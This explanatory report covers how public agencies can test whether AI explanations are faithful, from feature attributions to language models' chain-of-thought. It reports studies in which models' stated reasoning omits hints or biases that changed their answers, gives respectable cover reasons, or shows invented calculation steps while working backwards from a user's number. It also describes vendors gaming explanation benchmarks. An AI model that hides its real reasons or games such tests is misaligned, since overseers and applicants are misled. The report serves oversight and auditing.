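An explanation naming A and C does best on comprehensiveness, while one naming A and B does best on sufficiency. Both calculations are correct. The late report (A) and the change of address (B) add 0.5 only when both are present. Removing the late report therefore takes away the full 0.5, so also removing the change of address has no further effect, whereas also removing the overpayment (C) takes away another 0.2. But when the office keeps only two facts, it needs both A and B to preserve the 0.5.

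### Inputs that never occur

Removing a fact can also create a record unlike any the model was trained on. No one would write a film review with its most important words missing, and a model may never have seen a benefits record with a high rent, three children and an income of zero. If the score drops, the removed fact may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the unfamiliar record.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the results. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text had words missing, and sent intact texts to the original model as usual. Their program reported almost no confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words were missing, and full confidence when only those words remained.

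The trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-weight highlights on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method the researchers tested had scored without the trick. A vendor whose contract rewards a high score could do something similar, much as some diesel cars detected emissions tests. An honest vendor may also get a misleading score if its model happens to react strongly to incomplete records.

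An auditor can make altered records more realistic by taking replacement values from real applicants whose other facts are similar. She can then train a simple classifier to tell the altered records from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the model under test could probably tell them apart too, and she should distrust the result. However, a realistic replacement can restore the fact that was removed. If the office removes an applicant's change of address but fills in a value that fits the applicant's recent change of phone number, the new value will often show a change of address again.

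### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency check which features an explanation names, but ignore the numbers attached to them. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, tests the numbers by treating an attribution as a forecast of how the score will change:

Infidelity = average of (forecast change − actual change)²

In symbols, this is E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²], where φ holds the attributions and I is a change to the input drawn from a chosen distribution. Lower values are better. For yes-or-no facts that the office sets to 0, the forecast φ·I is the sum of their attributions.

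The table below compares three explanations of the invented applicant's score. The last one assigns each fact the full drop in score that results from changing that fact alone.

| Attributions for A, B and C | Infidelity, changing one fact at a time | Infidelity, changing all three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.042 | 0 |
| LIME: 0.33, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| Single drops: 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

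The order reverses completely. The Shapley forecast is exactly right when all three facts change, but when only one changes it is typically off by about 0.20 (the square root of 0.042), which is a large error for scores between 0.1 and 0.8.

The choice of which changes to make to the input strongly affects which method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity for one particular distribution of changes, and that plain gradients are best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. When they removed square patches from images of handwritten digits, infidelity was 2.38 for gradients, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for an explanation they had designed to minimise infidelity for square patches. They acknowledge that this last result was to be expected.

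Low infidelity is useful if the changes tested are ones people care about. For example, an applicant who wants to know what would happen if the office corrected one entry needs an explanation that scores well in the middle column.

Vendors may also advertise that their explanations are stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. An office should not accept stability as a substitute for faithfulness because, as Yeh and colleagues note, the most stable explanation possible is one that never changes. The two can still improve together. When they averaged a gradient explanation over noisy copies of each digit, it became more stable, and its infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84 on a version of their test that added random noise.

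### Retraining without the features

Another response to strange inputs is to let the model get used to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the features of every case by the explanation under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50 percent, with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data.
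3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data, several times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full data.

ROAR drop = accuracy with all features − accuracy after removing the top-ranked ones and retraining

A bigger drop is better, and the drop should exceed the one from removing features at random.

For the random comparison, the researchers replaced 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph at random. A network that had classified 76.68 percent of the original photographs correctly classified only 0.5 percent of the altered ones correctly, but it reached 63.53 percent after they retrained it on altered photographs. Most of the drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information, so removal tests without retraining could make almost any explanation appear to have identified important pixels.

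On the ROAR test, three popular methods of the time (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. ROAR became a standard benchmark.

ROAR can mislead a government auditor because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model that made the decisions. In the earlier example, the phone number changes exactly when the address does, but the invented formula uses only the address. If the auditor removes the address and retrains, the new model can use the phone number instead and lose no accuracy. She might then wrongly conclude that the address was unimportant to the model that flagged the applicant. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once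 the last copy of the information is gone.

A retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Similarly, if an explanation method marks two facts as important for flagged applicants and one for everyone else, a model retrained with those facts removed can identify flagged applicants by their two blanks.

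*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that blurring explanations can improve their ROAR scores. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a similar filter did so in 74. This is probably because blurred maps cause solid patches to be removed, which takes away more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. When the researchers erased 90 percent of each image at random, without using any information about a model, retrained accuracy was 5.3 percent if they erased a single block and 62.0 percent if they erased scattered pixels. ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, had the same weakness.

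They also construct a case with two features, only the first of which predicts the outcome. An explanation that always names the first feature gets the best possible ROAR score, even for a model that relies on the second. ROAR therefore partly measures which features are useful for predicting the outcome. That may be useful to a developer choosing what data to collect, but not to a claimant asking why a particular model flagged her.

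### Models with a known answer

If researchers build the model themselves, they can know in advance what the explanation should contain. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes two ways to do this. In a "white box check", researchers apply the explanation method to a transparent model as if it were a black box. In a "controlled synthetic data check", they train a black box on artificial data whose structure they know.

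Yeh and colleagues did something similar with captioned pictures of birds and frogs. They trained one network that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption, then checked each by giving it only the image or only the caption. The network that relied on the caption was right 98 percent of the time with the caption alone and about half the time with the image alone.

Sixteen people then saw explanations and had to say whether the network had used the image or the caption. They were right 47 percent of the time with plain gradients and 53 percent with integrated gradients. With an explanation designed for low infidelity when half the picture disappears, they were right 88 percent of the time (28 of 32 answers). The sample is small, and the third explanation had an advantage because the researchers had built it around the two halves of the picture. The failure of the other two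 methods is harder to dismiss, because people guessing between the two possible answers would have done about as well.

The office can run a white box check on the invented model, for example by adding the change of phone number, which the formula ignores, and seeing whether the explanation gives it zero. This would catch the version of SHAP that credits the phone number as much as the address. However, the formula does not determine the right numbers for A and B, because they add 0.5 together and no list with one number per fact can express that. The office can therefore use a known model to determine which features an explanation should include, but this may not settle how to divide a joint effect.

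Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested explanations on evidence that the model never saw. Using records of 307 people, Kamalov hid up to four costly sets of medical data, such as brain scans, from models that predict dementia. The models filled the gaps by five different strategies. Kamalov then measured the share of the explanation that went to the missing data:

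Phantom share = absolute attributions of the missing inputs ÷ absolute attributions of all inputs

In Kamalov's view, the share should be zero. It averaged 12 to 23 percent, depending on the strategy, and was 28 to 45 percent when all four sets were missing.

Benefit offices have incomplete files too. If the office had no record of whether the invented applicant had received an overpayment, and its software filled in a 1, the Shapley values would give that guess 0.20 out of 0.70, a phantom share of 29 percent. Kamalov's standard can be questioned here, because the guess did add 0.20 to her score, so the attribution describes the model correctly. A letter telling her that she had received an overpayment would be false. Whether the attribution fails the test depends on whether it is meant to describe the model's calculation or the evidence in her file.

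### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is the main reason tests disagree. They construct a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output. The first explanation scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

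One might think that two of the tests must be measuring faithfulness badly, or that the researchers behind them mean different things by the word. Shanklin and colleagues reject both readings. They rewrite eight existing tests in a common form and find that all of them check a claim about the model against its behaviour. The tests differ in three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
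- what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the comparisons into a single number

Faithfulness has been called "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation to be accurate, but when an explanation only lists two facts, its meaning is unclear. The list might mean that the score depended on those facts, or that they were enough to produce it.

For the invented letters, the right test depends on what the letter claims. If it means "your score depended on these facts", comprehensiveness is a reasonable test, and it favors A and C. Sufficiency is the better test if the letter means "these facts were enough", and it favors A and B. The office could also decide that the letter should explain the flag instead of the score. Removing either pair ends the flag, so comprehensiveness no longer separates them. Keeping only A and B gives a score of 0.6, which the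 office still flags, while keeping only A and C gives 0.3, which it does not. The two tests therefore no longer conflict, and A and B are the better reasons.

If every setting may have its own test, as this argument allows, a vendor can look for a test that its explanations pass and invent a justification afterwards. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the choices need support from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. That helps only if somebody other than the vendor judges the support. Their account also allows for tests that are simply bad at measuring what they are meant to measure, for example because they use unrealistic inputs. It covers only tests that compare inputs on a fixed model, which excludes ROAR and the randomisation test.

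Sun likewise concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Shanklin and colleagues go further and work out what can be decided in a particular setting.

### Credit denial notices

In American lending, for example, a creditor that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons". Regulation B implements this duty, which dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation does not require creditors to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use one particular method for choosing the reasons.

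The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it changed other parts of Regulation B. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law and the official interpretation on notices remain in force.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to give a refused applicant, and the bank applied for a patent on it. The procedure first groups related features, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, calculates each factor's Shapley value, and gives the factors with the largest values as the reasons.

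Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the setting justifies. Their answer is fairly clear for the reference applicant, who should be close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the relevant comparison is with someone who only just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparing them with someone whose finances are excellent is less helpful for that. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

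The answer about joint effects is less clear. Suppose four factors raise an applicant's risk, measured in log-odds:

- A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4, but only together.
- Missed payments add 3.
- Recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for enquiries. A notice with two reasons therefore lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

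Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this case but fail where either of two bad facts is enough to trigger a penalty. When both are present, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. The rules require the principal reasons without saying how to rank joint effects, and dividing those effects among the factors makes some sense if "principal" means the largest share of responsibility.

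Given the purpose of a benefits office's letter, it seems more useful to report how correcting each fact would change the score than to report each fact's share of it. Suppose the overpayment in the invented model added 0.3 instead of 0.2. The applicant would score 0.9, and the overpayment would have the largest Shapley value. A letter with room for one reason would name the overpayment, even though correcting it would leave her flagged. Correcting either the late report or the change of address would remove the flag, so she would do better to dispute one of those.

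### A test plan

An office can avoid much of this trouble by deciding what its explanations mean before anyone tests them.

1. **Write down the claim.** It should be a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "these two facts together were enough for the flag, and changing either one would have removed it".
2. **Choose the comparisons.** For this claim, the office keeps the named facts while varying the others, then changes each named fact alone. It records where the replacement values come from and why they are realistic.
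3. **Choose a control.** The explanations should do clearly better than reasons picked at random.
4. **Set the sample and the pass mark,** in writing, before seeing any results.
5. **Report every test that was run,** including the ones the explanations failed.

The office can start with a randomisation test to rule out explanation methods that ignore the model. It should run the remaining tests on the frozen model it uses.

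For the invented applicant, the letter naming the late report and the address passes, because varying the overpayment gives a score of 0.6 or 0.8 and the office flags her either way. The letter naming the late report and the overpayment fails, because changing the address lowers her score to 0.3 and removes the flag. Changing the late report has the same effect, so a letter naming two of her three facts at random would pass one time in three. A pass rate of 40 percent across applicants like her would therefore be poor evidence for any method.

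The sample size limits how low an error rate the office can claim. If it tests 300 randomly chosen letters and none fails, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all letters are wrong. If five fail, the true rate could be as high as 3.5 percent. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how faithful an explanation must be, and the office cannot derive that threshold from statistics either. A developer looking for faults can tolerate a few wrong explanations in a hundred, but a claimant who appeals on the wrong ground may lose a benefit. Somebody accountable to the public, rather than the vendor, should therefore set the threshold.

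When the facts are yes-or-no, the office does not have to rely on a sample. Checking the invented letter takes three extra runs of the model, which a computer can do before the letter goes out. The office can hold back any letter that fails the check and have an official work out the reasons by running altered cases.

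## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

The British Home Office tested a language model on asylum casework in 2024. The tool summarised interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims, which saved about 23 minutes per case according to the department's evaluation. The department removed 9 percent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The following year, a software engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a language model to label contracts that the department might cancel. The newsroom ProPublica found that his program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract.

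A model that can do this work can also recommend a decision and write the reasons for it. These reasons are in full sentences that refer to the file, so they are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, and an official may be tempted to copy them into the decision letter. Because language models are very good at producing plausible text, it is especially important to test whether the reasons are faithful.

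### Written reasons are more output

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it runs all the text so far through a large calculation, whose intermediate results researchers call activations, to get a probability for every possible next word. It produces both the decision "refuse" and the explanation "because the bank statements are missing" this way. It does not copy its activations into the text, so the missing statements may be the real reason for the refusal, or the model may have mentioned them only because such phrases usually follow "because" in a refusal.

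Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Because each new word depends on the words before it, this text can influence the answer, unlike reasons written afterwards. But it may have little influence in a given case, and something in the file that it never mentions may have a lot. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) therefore treats the chain of thought as another output to check rather than a true account of the computation.

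A government office may not have access to the model's chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels of access: the activations, the raw reasoning text, the provider's summary of that text, and the explanation shown to the user. A summary can omit uncertainty or corrections that appear in the raw text. Testing the raw text therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanation in the letter is faithful.

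Reasons that a model gives only when asked afterwards deserve the least trust. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that normally appeared over 99 percent of the time, such as Albert Einstein among the scientists. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning text, such as one about avoiding Einstein because propagandists had co-opted his name. The expected item then appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of lists, depending on the model and the kind of sentence.

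When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the planted reason in 14 to 71 percent of cases if it was a mild one like this. If the planted reason was hatred of humans, they gave it in only 1 to 18 percent of cases and otherwise offered a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when Einstein was still on the list. But correcting this could not raise any model's rate for the hateful reasons much above 20 percent. An office should also find out whether its software deletes the reasoning text before the next question, as many chat services do, because the model then has to answer "why?" without that text.

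### Planting a hint

One way to test a chain of thought is to add a cue to the question that should not affect the answer and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

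Young repeated this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Among the six hints, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for an answer that the model had supposedly given before. An earlier decision about the same person, which case files often contain, is a similar kind of hint.

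A second paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, uses the same questions and models but looks separately at the reasoning text and the final answer. It classifies 10,506 influenced cases by where the hint came up:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An office that kept only the answers would find no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. If it also kept the reasoning text, it would miss the hint in 11.8 percent of cases. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of the 819 answers that the hint had influenced, but it mentioned the hint in 93 percent of the reasoning texts.

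The 11.8 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Young looked for mentions of the hints by searching for keywords, such as "source" for hints hidden in metadata and "pattern" for visual ones. A text can contain these words for other reasons, and it can describe a hint without using them. Young also counted a case as influenced whenever the model chose the hinted wrong answer, but the model would sometimes have made that same mistake without the hint, in which case there was no influence to mention.

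*CRoS* (2026) describes a better design. The researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and the hint always points to a wrong answer. They also ask open-ended questions, so that the model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by luck. Their score is then:

Acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence ÷ all answers that changed from correct to the hinted wrong one

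Researchers still have to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. A chain of thought might mention that the user is a conservative and then argue for the conservative position without stating that the model is adapting its answer to the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, count only a stated decision to tailor the answer as acknowledgment. They gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing a cue about somebody's preferences. The cue was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched. It was either a plain summary or a raw document, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

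Their main measure is the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without a stated decision to do so:

Unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 60 percent of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. In all 15 models, the decision appeared less often in the reasoning when the cue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. This is a problem for government casework, where a model would normally get its facts from a database or a scanned letter. Tests that put hints in the question probably overstate how complete the stated reasons would be in an office. Instructing the models to attribute information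 to its source narrowed the gap in only seven of the 15, sometimes because the results for user messages got worse.

### Changing a fact in the file

Hints such as a leaked answer key are artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues instead change a fact about the person and leave the rest of the file alone. They had seven models screen job applicants, approve loans and admit students. For each attribute, they wrote two versions of every file and counted the pairs in which the decision differed. They call an attribute an unverbalized bias if it passes two tests:

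- The changes favour one version significantly more often than the other.
- The reasoning cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it ("the applicant is a Hindu") does not. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other. An official who read only one of the two explanations would have found nothing wrong with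 it.

The researchers checked the method by instructing a model to apply particular biases, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method caught 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. It can find only biases that a person or another model has proposed for testing.

### An invented test of nationality

Suppose an agency uses a language model to recommend whether to grant a hardship payment, for which nationality is legally irrelevant. There is some reason to suspect that nationality could affect the recommendations anyway. In simulated immigration decisions, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) estimated that, compared with a reference country, coming from Germany had an effect of +0.28 on GPT-4's choices and coming from Mexico had an effect of −0.25. For human participants, the estimates were +0.20 and +0.03. GPT-4 is an old model, so the agency runs its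 own test.

The test runs the model on 200 files, all from applicants of one nationality, and records the model's decisions. It then runs the same files again, and 6 decisions change because the model picks its words partly at random. Finally, it replaces the nationality with another throughout each file and runs the files again, and 18 decisions change.

If nationality made no difference, the third run would be just another rerun, and about 6 changes would be normal. The agency should therefore compare the 18 changes with 6, not with zero. If no file changed in both runs, chance alone would split the 24 changes at least this unevenly about one time in 44. If some files did change in both, the evidence is stronger. The agency can be fairly confident that the swap affected some decisions. Its best estimate of the effect is 12 in 200, or 6 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 percent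 to 11 percent.

The agency also needs to know which way the decisions changed. If 14 of the 18 applicants lost the payment when their nationality changed and 4 gained it, the group lost a net 10 payments. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 32. Arcuschin and colleagues' test uses only this split. It needs no rerun because random changes should go both ways about equally. But it would find nothing if 9 applicants had lost the payment and 9 had gained it, even though the swap would still have changed more decisions than a rerun did.

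The agency has shown only that the edit had an effect, which may not be due to nationality itself. If the agency changed the nationality but left a birthplace or language that no longer fits, the model may have reacted to the inconsistency. The agency can check for this by making an equally harmless edit, such as changing the street name, and counting the changes again. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to find edits that altered more than the intended attribute, and this removed 42 percent of their candidates.

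Next, officials read the reasons for both versions of the 18 files. Suppose the reasons cite nationality in 4 pairs and omit it in the other 14. Some of those omissions are probably correct, because about 6 of the 18 changes were probably random and had nothing to do with nationality. Even if all 6 are among the 14, that leaves about 8 unfaithful explanations, where nationality mattered but the reasons did not cite it. The estimate of 6 is uncertain, though. The true rate of random change could be as high as 6.4 percent, or 13 files, which could leave only one unfaithful explanation.

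The agency cannot tell from single runs which of the 14 cases these are, but it can find out by running each case 20 times in each version, or 560 runs in total. If an applicant gets the payment in 19 of 20 runs with her real nationality and in 6 of 20 with the other, then nationality has a large effect on her case, and reasons that never mention it are incomplete.

In the 182 files where the decision stayed the same, the stated reasons may still be incomplete. Changing the nationality may have raised the chance of a refusal in some of them from, say, 10 to 30 percent without producing one in this test. A model may also cite nationality in a case where it made no difference.

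### Cutting and editing the reasoning

The tests so far change the file and read the reasons. Another group of tests changes the reasons and watches the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with half the text, or none of it, the rest did little to produce that answer. *LIFT* (2025) writes this test as a formula:

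Effect of step i and everything after it = log p(answer | question, full reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning before step i)

Suppose the agency's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning. If the probability falls to 0.30 when the agency cuts everything after the first sentence, the effect is log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10. If it falls only to 0.88, the effect is 0.02, and the model was already almost as likely to refuse after the first sentence as after its full reasoning.

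Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on easy science questions. They also planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. This test ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

Two further tests checked for less obvious problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit did not come from having more text to compute over. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the choice of words did not carry hidden information. The researchers caution that each test can rule out only one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

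The newer studies also find that the result depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in correct reasoning by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, and made it continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning problems. These figures are not fully comparable, because the arithmetic errors were wrong numbers and the others were wrong statements. But when Jia and Mu planted wrong statements in the arithmetic too, the figure was still only 6.5 percent.

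A low figure may mean that the model ignored its own text, or that it noticed the error and corrected it, as a careful reasoner should. Jia and Mu used another model to tell these apart, but the share of other cases it classed as ignoring the text ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on how they worded its instructions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text often made the remaining reasoning more than 50 percent longer, even where the final answers held up. A test that looks only at the answer would miss this effect.

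Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often settles within a single sentence of its reasoning. On average, this happened 13 to 23 percent of the way through the reasoning for one Gemma model, depending on the task, and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. After that point, the text often includes doubts and rechecks, but the answer seldom changes. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when the researchers altered 20 percent of the numbers before the settling point, and in 95 percent when they altered 20 percent of the numbers after it.

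Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer, which goes somewhat too far. In the first condition, they had also deleted everything after the settling point, so the model had no chance to catch the altered numbers. A real check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut late steps from eight models' reasoning on seven benchmarks and found that these steps were mostly padding on simple tasks, but that cutting them removed real computation on harder ones.

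Where the edit comes also matters. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a model had to handle files according to whether they were locked. The researchers changed a statement about a file's status after the model had finished planning, and this affected whether the model moved the file in only one pair of cases. In one edited text, the file was now described as unlocked, but the next line still contained the plan not to touch it, and the model followed the plan. A late edit like this shows how the model uses the finished text, but not how it arrived at the plan.

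For a benefits office, the main weakness of all these tests is that they cannot detect a reason the model left out. Suppose an applicant's nationality makes a model more likely to write that the bank statements look unreliable, and that sentence then leads to a refusal. Cutting the sentence will change the answer, so the reasoning passes the test because the model did rely on it. The test does not show why the model wrote the sentence about one applicant and not another.

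### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation ought to be good for. If it reveals the model's criteria, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, answer yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a second, real person who differed in at most two facts. They did so once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

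Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that was achieved. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 percent. A gain of 100 percent was not possible because the models did not always answer the same question in the same way. The researchers collected repeated answers from two models, for which this randomness limited the possible gain to 78 and 91 percent. Both achieved about 35 percent.

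In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong when they were given it. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

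These results are compatible with those of the hint tests, because an explanation can easily do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Suppose the invented agency's model decides mostly on income and missing documents, and its reasons describe those rules accurately but never mention nationality. Without the reasons, an observer correctly predicts 70 percent of decisions in similar cases. With them, she correctly predicts 94 percent, missing only the 6 percent that depend on nationality. The normalised gain is then (0.94 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 = 80 percent, more than twice what any real model achieved. A test limited to the decisions that nationality had changed would give the same reasons a score of zero.

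Both scores would be correct, because prediction tests average over many ordinary cases, while hint tests pick out the cases where something improper had an effect. A developer who wants to understand the model's usual behaviour could reasonably rely on prediction tests, but an applicant who suspects discrimination needs hint tests, since accurate reasons for most other people do not help her. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

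The gain may also not show faithfulness at all. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 34.2 to 31.2 percent for the Qwen 3 models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points for the other four families. The researchers take this consistent difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first model's reasoning. Language models apparently tend to apply similar criteria to such cases, so a plausible explanation from any of them helps. An office could get much of that benefit without any faithful self-explanation.

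Even tests of the same kind can give different results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to score better on one of four tests that cut or edit the reasoning, then measured their scores on the other three. The other scores improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. A vendor who trains a model to pass one of these tests may not improve its scores on the others, so the office should choose the test itself, as with explanations of features.

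### Looking inside the model

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the model's files can also examine its activations, which might reveal an influence that its stated reasons leave out. The best-known method produces attribution graphs. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute whose components tend to correspond to recognisable ideas, then trace which components activated which others between the question and the answer.

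In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded when a user suggested the result of a calculation it could not do. The written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed the model working backwards from the user's number, which could not have been established from the text alone. However, the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, Jia and Mu still described the method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Rudin's objection to stand-in models also applies, since the graph describes the original model only as far as the stand-in matches it.

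Methods that need less computing power look for a single pattern in the activations. Li and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that checked computer code for security flaws. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability. It worked well, but so did a classifier that read only the text. The probe may therefore have detected what the model had written rather than how it reached its verdict.

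They then removed the probe's pattern from the model as it worked, and 15 of 59 verdicts changed. As in the agency's test, interpreting that number requires a control. Removing randomly chosen patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the evidence that the probe's pattern mattered more than a random one is only borderline (p = 0.051). Removing the probe's pattern also eliminated the passage identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained one, which is somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.034).

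In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to an authority and looked for the mechanism by which the hints changed answers. Seven different analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism. The influence may be spread over many parts of the model, or the methods may be too weak, so this result does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful. An agency looking for where nationality enters a decision could easily get the same result.

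Most agencies could not use these methods, because the companies that sell the strongest models do not release the model files. An agency could require a downloadable model in its contract and accept somewhat weaker performance. But to test whether nationality affected one applicant's refusal, an agency can run her file 20 times in each version, which is cheaper than any of these methods and, in 2026, gives a clearer answer.

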